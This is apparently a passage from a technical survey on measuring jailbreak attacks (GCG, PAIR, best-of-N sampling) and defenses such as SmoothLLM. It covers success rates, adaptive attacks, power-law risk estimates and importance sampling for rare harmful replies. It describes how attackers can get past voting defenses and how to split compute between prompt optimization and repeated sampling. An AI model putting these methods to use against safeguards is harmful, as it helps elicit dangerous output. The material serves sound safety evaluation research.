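Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. With random character swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates below 1%. It was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model writes persuasive prompts in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

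The GCG prompts were optimized on undefended models, as in the first test of random padding, so these results do not measure how well SmoothLLM resists an attacker who accounts for its randomness.

Robey and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that the defense succeeds. It assumes that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if and only if at least k of its characters change. But the attacker chooses the string, and the guarantee is weaker for strings that still work after more changes, because their k is larger. The certificate for smoothed image classifiers, by contrast, covers every perturbation within its radius. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM instead.

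Lin, Niu and colleagues prove a more general result. The vote refuses a harmful request with probability at least 1 − e if each copy is refused with probability

$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1e}$$

For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, the theorem requires α to be at least 89%. This bound is described as tight, but a direct calculation shows that about 70% is enough. As with the k-unstable formula, the theorem does not limit how far an attacker can lower α.

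Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They argue that GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly because the vote has no gradient. Averaging gradients over the copies also failed, because changing characters can change the number of tokens, which gives the gradients different lengths. They instead averaged over copies with randomly changed tokens and tested the resulting prompts on SmoothLLM itself. These prompts were no more successful than ordinary attack prompts. However, the attack averaged over token changes rather than the character changes SmoothLLM makes, and it still aimed at a fixed reply, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness. The vote's lack of a gradient doesn't protect it either, because the score-function estimator doesn't need one.

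Lin, Niu and colleagues later ran PAIR directly against several defenses. The table shows PAIR's success rate when it attacked the undefended model and when it adapted to the defense. The last two rows use versions that learn which rewording to apply.

| Defense | Vicuna, not adapted | Vicuna, adapted | GPT-3.5, not adapted | GPT-3.5, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 56% | – |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 34% | 40% |
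| Random rewording (Ji) | 22% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Garbling and rewriting (Lin, Niu) | 20% | 22% | 12% | 16% |

Adapting the attack made only a modest difference. All of the PAIR results are even percentages, which suggests that the test used 50 requests, so a two-point gap would be a single request. Lin, Niu and colleagues tested only this gradient-free attack because the defenses are not differentiable, so a determined attacker could succeed much more often.

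SmoothLLM also made the models less useful. Accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 38.1% to 19.8% on Vicuna and from 63.2% to 44.0% on GPT-3.5. Rewriting the garbled prompts avoided most of this loss, with accuracies of 36.7% on Vicuna and 61.2% on GPT-3.5.

### Better prompts or more tries

If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the worst-of-N formula from the section on scoring. At p = 1%, 100 tries give a 63% chance of success. At p = 10%, ten tries give about the same chance, 65%. While p is small, an attacker who finds a prompt that is k times as likely to succeed therefore needs only about 1/k as many tries.

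Taking a vote changes this trade-off. In the next table, p is the chance that the reply to one randomly altered copy is harmful, and SmoothLLM returns a harmful reply only if at least six of the ten replies are harmful. The figures assume that the judge classifies every reply correctly.

| Harmful replies, p | No vote, 100 tries | Vote of ten, one try | Vote of ten, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
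| 10% | over 99.9% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 0.6% | 47% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 17% | over 99.9% |

The vote almost eliminates rare harmful replies, so repeating a weak prompt is useless. But repetition becomes effective again once a better prompt raises p to 20%.

Most published attacks use nearly all their computation to improve the prompt. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) examined how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of computation between improving the prompt and sampling replies. For the five attacks they tested, one optimization step took as much computation as 35 to 392 extra replies. With the same total computation, sampling more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points, and some attacks matched their original results with about a hundredth of the computation.

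The number of sampled replies also changed which model looked safer. After 250 GCG steps, the attack success rate with one reply per request was 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies per request, it was 87% on Gemma and 79% on Llama.

Beyer and colleagues also compared the prompts from each step of an attack. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved on the first prompt. An attack that samples a reply at every step can therefore appear to be improving its prompts when it is mostly sampling more replies. Even GCG mainly made refusals less common, without making the remaining replies more harmful.

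### When the tries are not independent

Under greedy decoding, sending the same prompt 100 times should produce the same reply each time, so repeating it doesn't help the attacker. Within one conversation, earlier tries affect later ones because the model's refusals stay in its context. An attacker who learns from each failure may raise p over time, and a provider that blocks suspicious accounts may end the attack early.

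Even when the tries for each request are independent, the formula does not hold for an average over many requests, because p varies between requests, as it does between images (see the section on scoring).

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. For a large number of tries n, the average success rate is then approximately

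$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks as a power of n. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean of p is 9%, and 100 tries succeed on about 74% of requests. If every request had the same p of 9%, the rate would be over 99.9%.

Results from Beyer and colleagues show the same slow growth. Without any attack, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 46% of requests within 50 tries and to 65% within 1,000. If p were the same for all requests, 46% after 50 tries would imply more than 99.9% after 1,000. Fitting Feng and colleagues' formula to the two measurements gives α ≈ 0.14 and predicts 75% after 10,000 tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured 74% for this model after 10,000 tries in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*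 (2026). The agreement is partly luck, because Angell, Singhal and colleagues used different requests and a stricter threshold for harm.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Wang and colleagues proved that no such prediction can be unbiased for a single request (see the section on scoring). Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by pooling requests and assuming a shape for the distribution of p. That assumption matters most for the rarest failures. A request with p = 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no harmful reply in 100 tries, in which case it looks the same as a request that never fails.

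### Measuring rare harmful replies

Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, with no jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply:

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

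These are small open models, so the rates are weak evidence about the much stronger systems in use in late 2026. But the results show that checking only a single greedy reply can miss a lot.

Two other studies examine smaller numbers of samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that tests with three or fewer samples per prompt greatly understated the risk. The average of three samples is unbiased, but when p = 5% it is zero 86% of the time. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concluded that a moderate number of samples reveals most of the harmful behavior observable in practice. This may not hold for rarer failures. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples.

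Plain sampling is impractical for very rare replies. Estimating p = 0.01% with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They draw replies from a modified copy of the model, Q, that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the change:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{P(y_i|x)}{Q(y_i|x)}\,H(y_i),\qquad y_i\sim Q$$

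A harmful reply that is 100 times as likely under Q as under the original model counts a hundredth as much. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q can produce every reply that the original model can. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities near 0.01%. The evaluator needs access to the model's weights.

Using this method, Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without trying to jailbreak the model could change p by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15% under the riskiest of 25 rewordings. The first figure is too small to confirm by direct sampling, but direct sampling did confirm that the wordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. Random rewording can therefore make a request more dangerous, so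 defenses of this kind have a reason to take a vote across several reworded copies instead of relying on one.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 100 harmless replies 63% of the time. The effect can be large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study, 100 samples for each of 50 harmful requests gave a success rate of 100% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as harmful, but about 42% when people read the replies.
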